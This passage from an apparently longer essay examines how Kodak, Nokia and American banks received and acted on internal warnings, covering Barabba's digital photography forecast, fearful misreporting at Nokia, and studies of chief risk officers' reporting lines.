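BGR's *The Invention Of Digital Cameras Was Almost Buried At Kodak* describes a device that took 23 seconds to record one black-and-white picture, 100 pixels square, on a cassette tape. Sasson predicted that the technology would challenge film in 15 to 20 years, which was a sensible guess. His pictures had 10,000 pixels, and matching an ordinary cheap film camera took about 2 million, 200 times as many. If the number of pixels doubled every two years, closing the gap would take about 15 years.

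Sasson later summed up management's response as "that's cute—but don't tell anyone about it", which the consultant Chunka Mui quotes in *How Kodak Failed*. The remark has probably shaped Kodak's reputation more than anything else. But the managers' objections were correct in 1975 and remained so for many years.

A second warning came from Larry Matteson, who later became a Kodak vice president. *The Economist* reported in January 2012 that Matteson recalled writing a report in 1979 predicting that government reconnaissance would switch to digital first, then professional photographers, and finally the mass market, all by 2010. His post in 1979 is unclear. *Kodak’s Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022), an earlier and longer version of their research, lists his positions only from 1985, when he was group vice president for commercial information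 systems. It also reports that, in internal forecasts from 1978, Kodak expected digital photography to replace film in the 2000s, which makes his recollection easier to believe.

### Barabba's study

Barabba came to Kodak in 1981 from the United States Census Bureau, which he had directed twice. That August, in Tokyo, Sony demonstrated the Mavica, an electronic camera that stored still pictures on a small magnetic disk. Around the same time, one of the largest retailers that developed film for Kodak's customers asked Barabba whether it should worry about digital photography. According to Mui, who worked with Barabba at a consultancy, Barabba responded with an extensive research project, which Kodak's chief executive, then Walter Fallon, supported.

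The study compared the technologies behind film and digital photography and estimated how quickly customers would adopt each. It considered the cost of digital equipment, the quality of images and prints, and whether cameras, displays and printers from different makers would work together. Compatibility mattered because a digital camera was useless on its own. The electronic camera Canon began selling in 1986 cost $2,595, and the device for viewing its pictures on a screen cost another $2,695. Four in five film cameras then in use had cost less than $50.

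Barabba concluded that digital photography could replace Kodak's film business, but that few people would adopt it for some time, so Kodak had roughly ten years to prepare. The study also identified milestones to watch for. One was a camera with a million pixels, when digital photography could begin to be viable on its own.

| Year | Source of the warning | Position in Kodak | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
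| 1975 | Sasson | Engineer in the Apparatus Division's laboratory | A challenge to film between 1990 and 1995 |
| 1978 | Internal forecasts | Unknown | Replacement of film in the 2000s |
| 1979 | Matteson | Unknown for that year | A switch in stages, with the mass market last, by 2010 |
| 1981 | Barabba | Head of market intelligence | About ten years to prepare, so until about 1991 |

Mui does not say who Barabba's manager was. Barabba's title suggests a central unit, and a study Fallon supported almost certainly reached him. But a chief executive can support a project by someone whose pay and promotion depend on a marketing executive. The Kodak case is therefore only weak evidence about formal reporting lines, though it is good evidence about what access to the chief executive can achieve.

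Kodak's leaders had understood the question. On 28 October 1981, two months after Sony's demonstration, Kodak's president, Colby Chandler, told financial analysts that the company had the technology to build an all-electronic camera, according to its magazine for shareholders (Kodak, 1981). Chandler saw no need for such a camera yet, because it was not clear that it would offer customers as much as film did. He said the decision would depend on "an assessment of its place in the amateur market". Barabba's study set out to provide more or less that assessment. Chandler became chief executive in 1983.

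Mui calls the study remarkably accurate, and it was accurate about the early years. When the ten years were up in 1991, CNN Money (1991) reported that the Mavica and similar cameras were selling badly because their pictures were crude and their prices high. If anything, Barabba's date was too early, and the forecasts from 1978 were closer. Worldwide sales of digital cameras did not pass a million a year until 1999, and they did not overtake sales of film cameras until 2002.

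### What Kodak did with the ten years

According to Mui, Kodak did little to prepare and used digital technology mainly to improve film, but Vinokurova and Kapoor found that it spent a third of its research budget on digital technologies from the early 1980s. They drew on annual reports, internal documents and interviews with 27 people who had taken part in Kodak's decisions. Kodak created a separate consumer electronics unit in 1984, which became the Electronic Photography unit two years later. In 1986 its researchers built the first sensor with more than a million pixels. In 1987 it introduced a range of devices for storing, displaying and transmitting electronic pictures, and in 1991 it began selling a digital camera for professionals.

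A securities analyst, Ty Govatos, complained that Kodak's "10-year panic in electronic photography" was losing the company between $200 million and $400 million a year. His complaint suggests that Kodak was paying attention to the technology.

The two accounts rely on different witnesses. Vinokurova and Kapoor interviewed 27 people but not Barabba, and many of the 27 had reason to defend their own work. Another of their main sources was letters to shareholders, which also tend to flatter management. However, Mui is less reliable on some details. Kodak bought a drug company, Sterling, for $5.1 billion in 1988, and Mui says that it later sold the pieces for about half that price, but the three sales that Vinokurova and Kapoor list add up to about $6.2 billion.

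Mui's claim about where the money went is better supported. Much of it went into hybrid products that kept film in use. The Photo CD, which Kodak announced in 1990, let people take pictures on film and also receive them on a disc. Each picture had about 18 million pixels, a far higher resolution than any digital camera offered, but the product failed with consumers. Vinokurova and Kapoor think it would have suited businesses such as estate agents, but Kodak aimed it at consumers because the consumer division was the largest and had the money to launch it. In 1996 Kodak and four Japanese companies brought out a new film format with some digital features. They expected to sell eight million cameras for it in 1997 and sold fewer than half that number. Mui says Kodak alone spent more than $500 million on the system.

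Executives defended this approach openly. Ray DeMoulin, the group vice president for professional products, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that anyone who wanted the highest quality needed film as the input, with electronics "in between". That was true at the time, but the approach also allowed Kodak to spend heavily on electronics without deciding what would happen to the company when film lost its advantage in quality.

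Kodak sometimes held back a digital product. In 1989 Sasson and a colleague, Robert Hills, built a 1.2-megapixel camera with a memory card. BGR says the camera was good enough to sell but Kodak chose not to, apparently for fear of hurting film sales. Kodak may have lost less by this decision than it seems, because the professional camera it released two years later had a similar resolution and cost at least $20,000, and Kodak sold 974 of them between 1991 and 1994.

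The choice of a new chief executive was probably more important. When Chandler retired, the board passed over Phil Samper, who understood digital technology well, and chose Kay Whitmore, who had spent three decades in the traditional film business. Whitmore promised to keep Kodak closer to film and photographic chemicals. The board fired him in 1993 and hired George Fisher from the electronics company Motorola.

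Kodak's leaders did not ignore the warnings. They seem to have understood them, and they spent a great deal of money on digital technology. But in the 1980s they still assumed that film would remain at the centre of the business and that digital products should support it, or at least not get in its way.

### Whether there was a good decision to make

Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, doubts that a better response to the warnings would have saved the company. In *The Real Lessons From Kodak’s Decline* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2016), he argues that senior managers knew what was coming and constantly tracked how fast digital was replacing film, but that the new business could not support a company of Kodak's size.

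Film was very hard to make. Kodak coated sheets of plastic 60 inches wide with as many as 24 layers of chemicals, at 300 feet a minute, in the dark. Only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert could seriously compete, so margins stayed high. Digital cameras, by contrast, are made from parts that any competent engineer can buy, so hundreds of firms entered the market. Kodak's knowledge of chemistry was of little use in making digital cameras, and companies such as Sony could spread the cost of their sensors across video cameras and other products.

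Film production was also hard to scale down. Suppose, with invented figures, that a factory costs $100 million a year to keep open. If it makes 100 million rolls, each roll has to cover $1 of that cost, and if it makes 25 million, each has to cover $4. Kodak could not make a large batch and store it, because film deteriorates. Smaller production lines would have needed new investment in a dying product. Dropping the less popular films would have given the photographers who used them another reason to go digital.

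A second invented example shows why even a manager who believed Barabba's study might have chosen to wait. Suppose a family with a film camera earns Kodak $30 a year, and selling that family a digital camera earns $10 once. As long as no competitor has a good digital camera, each family that Kodak converts costs it $30 a year. Once competitors have one, the family will give up film anyway, so Kodak may as well earn the $10. The sensible plan is to master the technology early and sell it late, which is roughly what Kodak did. But by then so many other companies are selling digital cameras that the $10 has shrunk to almost nothing.

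Managers can therefore believe a warning without having a profitable way to act on it. Kodak's executives could accept Barabba's forecast about cameras, but to act on it profitably they needed a business that could replace the income from film, and the forecast did not include one. Shell's head of refining, by contrast, already had a plan that higher oil prices would make more profitable. Cheaper sensors did not make anything Kodak owned more profitable, except perhaps its patents, which later brought in licence fees.

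The best evidence for Shih's view is that Kodak eventually succeeded in digital cameras. Its digital photography business broke even in 2003, and it led the American market in 2004 and 2005. Then smartphones took away the market for separate cameras. Even if Kodak had responded very well to the 1981 warning by making digital cameras, it would have run into the same problem.

Kodak also lost money by moving early. In 1997, the year Fisher had expected the digital business to break even, it lost $440 million. "We thought that digital would come fast," Fisher said, and when it did not, Kodak needed an interim strategy. In Lehigh Business' interview *Natalya Vinokurova on What Happened to Kodak?* (2025), the historian makes the same point about the whole period: Kodak saw the change coming but did not know when it would arrive.

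There are good reasons not to accept all of Shih's argument. He arrived in 1997, well after Barabba's ten years had run out, and he is defending a business he ran. Stephen Waybright, an engineer at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, replied to the article that the company had wasted its chance before Shih came. In 1990 Waybright was chief engineer of a digital imaging system at the Epcot theme park, with a print centre in Ohio that could deliver pictures anywhere in the continental United States the next day. His team wanted to open the print centre to people with home computers and build a picture-sharing service around it, but Kodak would grow digital products only where they did not threaten film. Another former employee, Craig McGowan, sided with Shih and remembered no lack of commitment. But McGowan had worked in Shih's unit, so he and Waybright may be describing different decades.

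Fujifilm is a bigger problem for Shih's argument, because it faced the same collapse and survived. Shih says Fujifilm succeeded by applying its skills in chemistry and coating to other products. Kodak had those skills too and tried something similar with Sterling, but it borrowed heavily to do so and had sold the business by the end of 1994. That same year it spun off Eastman Chemical, which became a major industrial company. So Kodak probably could have survived by moving out of photography, but nothing in Barabba's study, as Mui describes it, suggested doing so.

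Shih admits that Kodak's management also did not fully recognise what digital pictures would do to printing. Better foresight might have caught this. The company's last big bet was on home printers, which it launched in 2007, the year of the first iPhone, when people were about to start looking at photographs on their phones instead of printing them. Barabba's study had treated good prints and compatible printers as conditions for digital photography to succeed. This suggests that the study was also based on the assumption that people would go on printing, so managers who followed it fully could still have made the same mistake.

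### What access to the chief executive left out

A forecast with a ten-year horizon is likely to outlast the executive who asked for it. Fallon stepped down as chief executive in 1983, and by 1991 Kodak was on its third chief executive since the study began. Barabba left in 1985 according to Mui, or in 1986 according to the Census Bureau's *Vincent P. Barabba*. Kodak's own laboratories produced the million-pixel sensor in 1986, the kind of advance the study had recommended watching for, but Mui reports that the strategy did not change. There is no sign that anyone at Kodak had the job of reconsidering the strategy when a milestone arrived, or that the company had agreed beforehand what it would do differently.

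Barabba came to see this as the main fault. In *Decision Loom* (2011), he regrets that some of his valid insights were "acknowledged but not implemented", though he is describing his whole career, not only his time at Kodak. *Learning by revisiting assumptions* (Barabba, 2018) proposes a decision process that makes a company recheck its forecasts. He thinks that with such a process Kodak could have sped up its own digital cameras, bought companies with leading technology, and put people who understood the technology in charge. A regular review would have been cheap, and it might have exposed the assumption about printing. But all of these steps would have taken Kodak further into digital cameras, where it eventually became a leader without earning enough to survive.

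Vinokurova and Kapoor put more weight on what Kodak expected its new businesses to earn. Managers measured copiers, drugs and digital cameras against film, and all of them looked like poor investments by comparison. Film kept selling well through the 1990s, so there still seemed to be time. On this account, the chief executive could have kept Barabba's study in mind and still found no investment that met the company's standards.

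The remaining choice was to stop trying to preserve Kodak as it was. It could have run the film business for cash, returned the money to shareholders and deliberately shrunk, or it could have sold itself while film was still valuable. In the mid-1990s Fisher and his finance chief looked for a buyer and talked to companies including Xerox, Intel, Hewlett-Packard and Procter & Gamble, without success. Kodak was still worth more than $26 billion on the stock market in 1996. Managers rarely propose winding down a company their careers depend on, so the directors, who answered to the shareholders, were best placed to consider these options. Mui does not say whether the board that chose Whitmore had ever seen Barabba's study.

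## Nokia: warnings lost between middle and top managers, then a board that asked for alternatives

Kodak's senior managers understood the warning but could not find a profitable way to act on it. Senior managers at Nokia, the Finnish company that sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007, also knew early about the competitor that would overtake them and ordered a response. But they did not know how far behind their own software was, largely because the people who knew were afraid to tell them. In September 2013 Nokia agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft.

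Timo Vuori of Aalto University and Quy Huy of the business school INSEAD studied Nokia twice. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016) describes how bad news got lost between middle and top managers from 2005 to 2010. *Regulating Top Managers’ Emotions during Strategy Making* (2022) continues the account to 2013, by which time a new chairman had changed how the board discussed strategy. Together, the studies show how Nokia handled bad news under two boards, although its chief executive, finances and main product also changed.

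### The warning about Apple

Nokia had a market intelligence group that forecast demand and analysed competitors. From 2001 it also ran WorldMap, a yearly scan of new technologies and customer habits. According to Vecchiato's *Strategic Planning and Organizational Flexibility in Turbulent Environments*, staff cut a long list of changes down to about ten topics, such as social networks and free communication, then looked for an "owner" inside the company to explore each one with prototypes or new ventures. As designed, this process was better than anything at Kodak, where nobody seems to have been responsible for revisiting Barabba's forecast.

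Timo Partanen, who worked in market intelligence at Nokia from about 2001 to 2009, says that his team foresaw Apple's entry into the phone market. According to *Inside Nokia’s iPhone Warning*, The Innovation Show's summary of a podcast interview with him, the team noticed that Apple had bought FingerWorks, a developer of touch interfaces, and had been recruiting wireless engineers for years. The team told top managers that Apple was about to enter their market. Right after Apple presented the iPhone in January 2007, the team circulated a presentation predicting that the iPhone would take about 30 percent of the market for phones costing more than €300. The slides became public through Aalto University's online *Nokia Design Archive* (2025). Daring Fireball's *Nokia’s Next-Day Internal Competitive Analysis of the Original iPhone* (2025) quotes the team's judgement that the touch-screen interface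 might set a new standard for the whole market.

Vecchiato concludes that WorldMap and the product plans based on it failed to anticipate the entry of Apple and Google. He and Partanen may be describing different parts of the company, but the evidence favours Partanen, at least on the iPhone. One manager told Vuori and Huy that Nokia had fairly good specifications of the iPhone about a year in advance, and that Nokia's lack of touch screens had been pointed out in a market review. Olli-Pekka Kallasvuo, the chief executive from 2006 to 2010, forwarded the message to his subordinates and asked them to act on it. Another manager remembered him raising touch screens at every meeting of the executive group. Vuori and Huy also saw confidential documents from the time confirming that top managers had made the matter a priority.

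Nokia was less prepared for the alliances around the iPhone. Partanen recalls that it was a real shock when Google and Yahoo announced they would put their products on Apple's phone.

Little is known about whom Nokia's market intelligence group reported to. The first study lists, among its interviewees, a market intelligence director four levels below the chief executive, and the group seems to have been a central unit that served top managers. It is unclear who decided its staff's pay and promotion. Partanen says that giving pessimistic forecasts to ambitious business units earned him "a black mark on the CV", so those units may have had some influence over his career even if he did not report to them.

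He gives several reasons why the warning changed so little. The presentation's detailed hardware specifications led many middle managers to conclude that the iPhone was a mediocre phone. Apple's initial target of about 1 percent of the market seemed to give Nokia years to respond. Most important, in his view, nobody had connected market intelligence to the routine decisions of product planners. As at Shell, the warning reached the top of the company but did not reach many of the people whose daily decisions it concerned.

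### How reports about the software became too optimistic

Kallasvuo's order to develop touch screens depended on software that Nokia did not have. Its main smartphone operating system, Symbian, was old and hard to work with, and MeeGo, the intended successor, was years from completion. The people who knew this best were middle managers, not risk staff. They worked in the software units and in the product units that commissioned software for each phone. Much like an embedded unit, they had to take any warning to the executives who set their deadlines and controlled their careers.

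To find out what had happened to these warnings, Vuori and Huy conducted 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts between November 2012 and February 2014. They asked people at different levels to describe the same events separately and pressed them for concrete details. They then labelled nearly 2,000 passages by content. They inferred fear when interviewees described a possible harm they could not fully control, or mentioned being afraid or having a racing heart. Vuori and Huy treated a fear as shared when several people described it.

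In their account, the trouble began because top and middle managers paid attention to different things. Top managers met large customers, watched competitors and read market intelligence. They expected middle managers to concentrate on carrying out orders, and discouraged questions about the strategy. The two groups therefore came to fear different things. One top manager remembered a 2007 talk in which Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, laid three smartphones on a desk and predicted that such devices would soon add no value because all the value would be in the cloud. Top managers also feared shareholders, who expected good results every quarter. They did not dare admit in public that Symbian needed replacing, because sales of Symbian phones might have collapsed.

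Middle managers were much less worried about Apple. Nokia's phones were selling in huge numbers, and the first iPhone lacked the fast 3G connection that Nokia's engineers valued. Middle managers feared their superiors and rival units. Informants often mentioned the temper of Jorma Ollila, the chief executive until 2006 and chairman until 2012. One recalled him shouting at someone in front of 15 vice presidents. Another described an executive pounding a table so hard that pieces of fruit flew off it. Nokia reorganised often, and some managers had to reapply for jobs at the company, while Finland had few comparable employers.

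Top managers were afraid of Apple and demanded touch-screen phones quickly. Middle managers promised to deliver them, often without believing they could. Top managers took the promises as evidence that the targets were realistic and kept up the pressure, which made it even harder to report a delay. One top manager later said that the products were always late, but "never late in [reporting] conversations". Phones that came out a year or two late were always reported to be a month or two from completion.

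An invented example shows the practical consequence of this. Suppose a phone needs another 18 months of work because its software is in poor shape. Spending six months on repairs first would cut the remaining work to six months, so the phone would be ready in 12 months instead of 18. An executive who knows this will order the repairs, but one who thinks the phone is two months from completion will refuse, because the repairs would seem to delay it to eight months. Refusing will seem sensible at every later review as long as the reports stay optimistic.

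The study gives several examples of people withholding or distorting bad news. A manager in a review meeting heard an absurdly early deadline for a part the whole product depended on. He meant to object, but his heart began to race and he kept quiet. A software unit that expected to be late said nothing because it thought another unit would have to admit to a delay first. It could then ask for six more weeks without taking the blame. One manager described a supervisor who had the points on a chart moved to make progress look better, then presented the chart to higher-level executives.

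Some people did speak up. Leaders of the MeeGo work told top managers to expect a delay of at least six months, and top managers told them to work faster. A software vice president said that whenever he explained what was impossible, somebody else promised to do it, and that he then lost some of his responsibilities. Another software leader had little to fear, because he had been at Nokia for more than 15 years and had earned millions of euros. He openly contradicted top managers, and they sidelined him. Top managers preferred people with a confident plan, who eased the managers' own anxiety. Fear therefore made middle managers less willing to give warnings and top managers less willing to believe them.

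A shorter reporting line would probably not have solved this problem. The software units already had formal and informal meetings with top managers, and Vuori and Huy reject the idea that a lack of opportunities to talk explains what went wrong. In Crawford and Sobel's model of advice, the adviser can say anything without penalty, but a manager at Nokia could lose his position for an honest answer. He might have found it hardest to give one in a direct meeting with the executive who could remove him.

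### How good the evidence for fear is

The interviews took place after Nokia's decline, when the informants already knew the outcome. Fear is also a fairly comfortable explanation for someone who misled a superior, since it shifts much of the blame to the superior. Vuori and Huy tried to test their account by showing it to 23 informants, of whom 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 people who had worked at Nokia in the period. Only 37 (11 percent) replied, and 34 of them confirmed the main findings, but people who recognised their own experience in the summary were probably more likely to reply.

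Documents from the time are more persuasive. In 2007 a Finnish newspaper reported that fear was driving Nokia's employees to join unions, and a consultant's report noted a lack of courage in the company. Two employees' private notes from 2005 to 2007 record fear among their colleagues. These documents make it quite likely that fear was widespread before the failure. It is harder to show how many reports fear changed, or by how much.

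Apple is an awkward comparison because Steve Jobs also frightened his middle managers and feared competitors, as Vuori and Huy acknowledge in a footnote. They think the difference was technical knowledge, because Jobs followed the iPhone's development closely and was hard to mislead. Nokia's top management team had no software engineers, and several members admitted they lacked the expertise. An expert can often tell how complete a prototype is by trying it, but a manager without a technical background has to believe the presenter. Fear may do the most damage when the person at the top cannot check what subordinates say. If so, Nokia might have gained more from one executive who understood operating systems than from a gentler chairman.

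### Other explanations of the decline

Lamberg and colleagues, in *The curse of agility*, look for the causes of Nokia's decline in its strategy and structure, and Vuori and Huy's interviews provide much evidence for this view. Nokia's five product units ran 40 to 50 product programmes a year, and each unit persuaded top managers that its next phone needed its own changes to the operating system. Software staff added these changes to an old design that they never had time to modernise, and eventually they could no longer maintain it. Top managers would have learned about this sooner from honest reports, but the structure would still have put the product units in conflict with the software units.

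Vecchiato blames the foresight methods themselves. He argues that they work when a company knows who its competitors and customers will be, as Shell largely did, but can mislead when an industry's boundaries are shifting. Nokia's planners correctly expected music, games and the internet to move onto phones, and concluded that Symbian should become the standard. Vecchiato thinks their confidence in this forecast made Nokia slow to react when Apple and Google arrived. Samsung instead sold phones with several operating systems, then concentrated on Google's Android when it grew fastest. Vecchiato's criticism holds up even if Partanen's team did foresee the iPhone, because a company can predict a competitor's arrival and still have too much faith in its own strategy.

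Apple and Google also had products that better suited what customers had begun to want. Both came from the computer industry and had been developing software for years. The market shares Vuori and Huy report suggest that older phone makers in general were in trouble. Between 2007 and 2010, Nokia's share of all mobile phones fell from 38 to 29 percent, while Motorola's fell from 14 to 2 percent and Sony Ericsson's from 9 to 3 percent. Unless fear was equally strong at Motorola and Sony Ericsson, it cannot be the main reason established phone makers lost market share.

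Accurate reports might not have led Nokia to a better choice. The obvious alternative was to use another company's operating system, but top managers hated the idea of becoming a mere hardware manufacturer. In September 2010 one of them compared phone makers that adopted Android to boys who wet their trousers to keep warm in winter. Fear convincingly explains why top managers were so surprised by their own products, such as the 2009 N97, which one of them called a total fiasco, but it explains much less about why Nokia lost the smartphone market.

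Explanations of this kind also change with a company's fortunes. Laamanen, Lamberg and Vaara studied how people explain Nokia's success and failure in hindsight. As late as 2008, management scholars were praising Nokia as a model of agility. Its frequent reorganisations fitted that story, and later fitted the story of frightened managers equally well. Vuori and Huy's two studies also differ. In the first, top managers understand the threat from outside but receive false reports from below. In the second, they avoid thinking about the threat. The two accounts can be reconciled if executives accepted that they needed a touch-screen phone but refused to consider giving up Symbian. However, 76 of the second study's interviews also appear in the first, so it does not independently confirm the first.

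### The board before and after 2012

The second study draws on 121 interviews, including nine with board members and 20 with top managers. Interviewees describe the earlier board as formal and hard to talk to. Executives presented in strictly controlled time slots, board members asked a couple of questions, and the meeting moved on. One top manager called the strategy presentations "always kind of a show". Another said that influential board members had told employees not to touch an iPhone or even mention it in the building. Ollila later defended a less active board, saying that strategic options were the managing director's responsibility and that capable people lower down should be left to do their work. This is a respectable view of a board's role, but it meant directors heard about strategy mainly from the people who had chosen it.

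Nobody asked Nokia's internal strategy team for alternatives in those years. Someone in a senior strategy post recalled that the team tried to solve the existing business's problems and never forced management to think about other options. Top managers also commissioned consultants to study what the iPhone meant for Nokia, but rejected their ideas.

The board replaced Kallasvuo with Stephen Elop in September 2010. In February 2011 Nokia announced an alliance with Microsoft and made Windows Phone its main smartphone system. When the new phones sold badly in 2012, top managers began to behave much as they had with Symbian. One said they pursued the Windows strategy without a Plan B. Another recalled that they reassured themselves by counting the thousands of applications available for the phones, many of which were irrelevant.

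Risto Siilasmaa, a board member since 2009, became chairman in 2012. He thought that executives who came to the board "with shaky knees" to sell a solution would leave out whatever counted against it. The board adopted written rules that members should hold informed, respectful debates and assume good intentions. Siilasmaa spoke privately to people who broke them, and one board member apologised to an executive in front of everyone for an aggressive remark. Board presentations began to include a slide called "What keeps me up at night", on which Elop listed his main worries. The board now expected a list of problems, so executives no longer had to decide whether to raise bad news.

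The board also separated the study of options from the choice between them. It required executives to develop several options and to keep working on those they disliked. One top manager admitted that the executives were so tired that they might otherwise have dropped three of five alternatives and kept the two they thought obvious. Outside consultants and an investment bank tested the options, and sometimes two consulting firms analysed the same one. One of the four most important options concerned Nokia Siemens Networks, a joint venture that made telephone network equipment.

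| Option | First reaction | What the analysis found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with Windows phones and ask Microsoft for more support | Favourable | Microsoft had little reason to pay more for phones that were not selling | Rejected |
| Make Android phones, perhaps with a partner | Favourable | No financial model gave a better value | Rejected |
| Sell the phone business | Strongly against | The business was losing money, and no plan would stop the losses | Microsoft agreed to pay $7.2 billion |
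| Buy Siemens's half of the networks venture | Against; the board had been trying to get rid of the business for seven years | Siemens would sell for less than the half was worth | Nokia paid $2.2 billion |

The executives eventually rejected both options they had liked and accepted both they had disliked. The analysis reversed their preferences, which is better evidence that they used it than a briefing or a polite discussion would be. For one top manager, the turning point came when the investment bank showed that the smartphone business, which he had thought of as Nokia's crown jewels, had a negative value.

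In 2012 the internal strategy team also began to study what Nokia could become if the phone business did not recover. Vuori and Huy describe a change in what the board and top managers wanted to know, but they do not report that the team had moved to a different part of the company or gained a new superior. If the team's reporting line did stay the same, this is a rare case of similar staff in a similar position producing very different work because their superiors asked a different question.

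Asking for alternatives also addressed one reason people had kept quiet earlier. A top manager from the Symbian years said he could not tell anyone the strategy was failing until the company had another option, just as a general cannot tell his troops that the battle is almost lost. When several options are already under study, people can criticise the current plan without seeming to say the company is finished.

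### Whether the board or the crisis explains the change

Vuori and Huy attribute the improvement to what they call emotion regulation. They argue that the board, the consultants and the negotiations with possible partners helped executives contain their first reactions long enough to study options they disliked. But executives also had better figures in 2013, which could have changed their minds even if nobody had calmed them down. The study cannot separate the two explanations, because the same meetings provided the figures and helped executives manage their reactions.

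The crisis is the more serious rival explanation. Nokia's market value had fallen from about $48 billion at the start of 2007 to about $6 billion in June 2012, and directors were discussing bankruptcy. Microsoft announced its own tablet that summer and later approached Nokia about buying the phone business. A board with a failing product, little time and a willing buyer may well decide to sell under any rules of discussion. Good alternatives had also become scarce, which made it easier to agree on one. In 2007, when the shares were rising, a proposal to sell the phone business would have seemed absurd.

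Still, a crisis on its own did not make Nokia's managers examine their strategy broadly. By August 2010 the company had lost half its market value, and the old board under Ollila made radical changes, appointing a new chief executive and, within six months, choosing a new operating system. But a strategy specialist recalled that a small circle had made the hard decisions of those years in a hurry and had listened too much to Nokia's own people. In 2012 the pressure was greater, yet managers again began by defending the current plan and considered a wide range of alternatives only after the board insisted.

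The comparison between 2010 and 2012 is the best evidence that the board's methods mattered, though it is far from conclusive. The leaders had also changed, and both Siilasmaa and Elop had seen the Windows strategy fail. Most of the interviews with directors took place after Nokia's market value had recovered to about $25 billion, when the directors had good reason to praise the process they had run. Some records from the time support their account. Siilasmaa said publicly in July 2012 that Nokia had contingency plans, and the company's annual report shows more than 60 board and committee meetings in a year. Nokia had also done more than discuss the Android option, since it released Android phones after announcing the sale to Microsoft.

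The crisis probably made directors willing to consider leaving the phone business, and the board's demand for options probably affected what they did next. The purchase of the networks business is the clearest example. The phone losses gave Nokia a reason to sell its phone business, but not to buy a business that the board had spent seven years trying to shed. The chief financial officer suggested the purchase when directors were asking for options, and they had analysts study the idea even though they disliked it.

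## Comparisons across many firms: foresight units and bank risk officers

Too many things changed at once at Shell and Nokia to tell how much the reporting line mattered. Comparing many companies could show this, if some are similar in size, business and finances but place their risk staff differently. Researchers who study foresight units have not made that comparison. Those who study banks have come closer, because large American banks disclose a good deal about their risk officers and the 2007–2008 financial crisis hit them all at about the same time.

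### Surveys of foresight units

Patrick Becker's *Corporate Foresight in Europe* (2002), an early overview, sorted companies by how they organised foresight work. In a "collecting post", employees gathered studies of the future alongside their other duties. An "observatory" was a separate unit with its own staff and a fairly narrow remit, while a "think tank" ranged more widely and served the whole company. Becker did not test which arrangement changed more decisions. In a 2008 article with the same main title, Cornelia Daheim and Gereon Uerz argued that companies were moving from following trends towards "open foresight", which involves more people inside and outside the firm. If they were right, a single reporting line describes modern foresight work less well than it described Shell's.

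Cinzia Battistella's *The organisation of Corporate Foresight* (2014) compared telecommunications companies. Staying within one industry removes some of the differences between markets, but a set of case studies is too small to separate the effect of the reporting line from that of other differences between the firms.

René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz used a larger sample in *The value contribution of strategic foresight* (2013), asking 77 large companies what they gained from formal foresight work. The companies reported four kinds of benefit: noticing change, interpreting and responding to it, influencing other organisations, and learning. These are the companies' own judgements, and a company that pays for a foresight unit has some reason to believe it is useful. Noticing and interpreting change are also only early stages of uptake.

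*Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (2018), by Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum, has the best design of the group. They compared how developed each company's foresight practices were in 2008 with how much foresight it needed, given how fast and unpredictably its surroundings were changing. They then looked at the company's results in 2015. Firms whose practices matched their needs were 33 percent more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown 200 percent more. The seven-year gap makes it less likely that good results funded the foresight, but a company that was well run in 2008 would probably have had both good foresight and good results later. Their measure of foresight practices also combines methods, people, culture and organisation in one assessment, so the study cannot isolate the effect of where the foresight unit sits in the company.

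None of these five works isolates the reporting line.

### Seven banks with a line to the board

A chief risk officer (CRO) is the executive responsible for measuring and limiting risk across a whole company, usually a bank or insurer. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested whether the CRO's reporting line affected how well banks performed in the crisis. They recorded how American banks organised risk management in 2006, then measured the return on each bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008. Because the arrangements were in place before the crisis, they could not have been a response to a bank's losses in it.

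Of the 372 banks in the full sample, only 85 of the larger ones described their CRO's reporting line in enough detail. The researchers checked 25 more banks at random and found complete information for none.

The table shows the main estimates, each comparing banks where the researchers recorded the given reporting line with otherwise similar banks where they did not. Return on equity here means profit over 2007 and 2008 as a share of the owners' capital at the end of 2006.

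| Recorded reporting line of the CRO | Number of banks | Difference in share return | Difference in return on equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the board | 7 | 24 percentage points higher | 9.5 points higher |
| To the chief executive | 6 | 28 percentage points lower | 17 points lower |

A $100 investment in the average bank among the 85 was worth about $74 at the end of 2008. Having the risk officer report to the board was associated with an estimated $24 more, and having the officer report to the chief executive with about $28 less. The estimates control for differences in size, capital, deposits, loans, sources of income, earlier share returns, market valuation, large shareholders and the make-up of the board. Also controlling for each bank's performance in the 1998 financial crisis made both differences slightly larger.

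Aebi and colleagues' explanation is that a chief executive who wants growth and a CRO who wants to contain risk have conflicting interests, so a CRO who reports to the chief executive may not get enough attention. This fits Crawford and Sobel's model, in which an adviser can convey less to a listener the more their preferences differ. But effects this large are suspect in a sample of 13 banks. If one of the seven banks did 70 points better than expected for an unrelated reason, such as a takeover bid, the group's average would rise by 10 points.

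The coding may also miss some reporting lines. In the sample of 85, 31 banks had a CRO among their top executives, yet for at least 20 of those the data show no reporting line to either the board or the chief executive. Some of these officers may have reported to the finance chief, which Aebi and colleagues describe as common for heads of risk before the crisis. Others may have reported to the chief executive without the annual report making this clear. If so, the six banks in the second row might be unusual mainly in what they disclosed.

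Other signs of a strong risk function did not predict better returns. Having a CRO among the top executives made no detectable difference. Banks with a board risk committee had lower returns unless the committee met often. At four meetings a year, about the average, the main estimate implies returns 11 or 12 points lower than without a committee, and the difference becomes positive only at seven meetings. Banks with more independent boards did no better, and did worse in some of the calculations. Aebi and colleagues think boards may have pushed banks to take risks that shareholders liked before the crisis. If so, reporting to the board helps only when the board wants to hear about risk.

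Banks also chose their own reporting lines, and the researchers say they found no valid way to correct for this statistically. A bank's caution may explain both why it had its CRO report to the board and why it lost less. Share prices also don't show whether any CRO gave a warning, or whether a bank sold or refused anything because of one.

### An index of the risk officer's standing

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012; revised version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli followed slightly fewer banks for much longer. They started with the 100 largest American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) and kept the 72 with publicly traded shares, which together held 78 percent of the banking system's assets in 2007. For every year from 1994 to 2009, they collected six facts from each company's filings.

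| Component of the index | Average over all banks and years |
|---|---|
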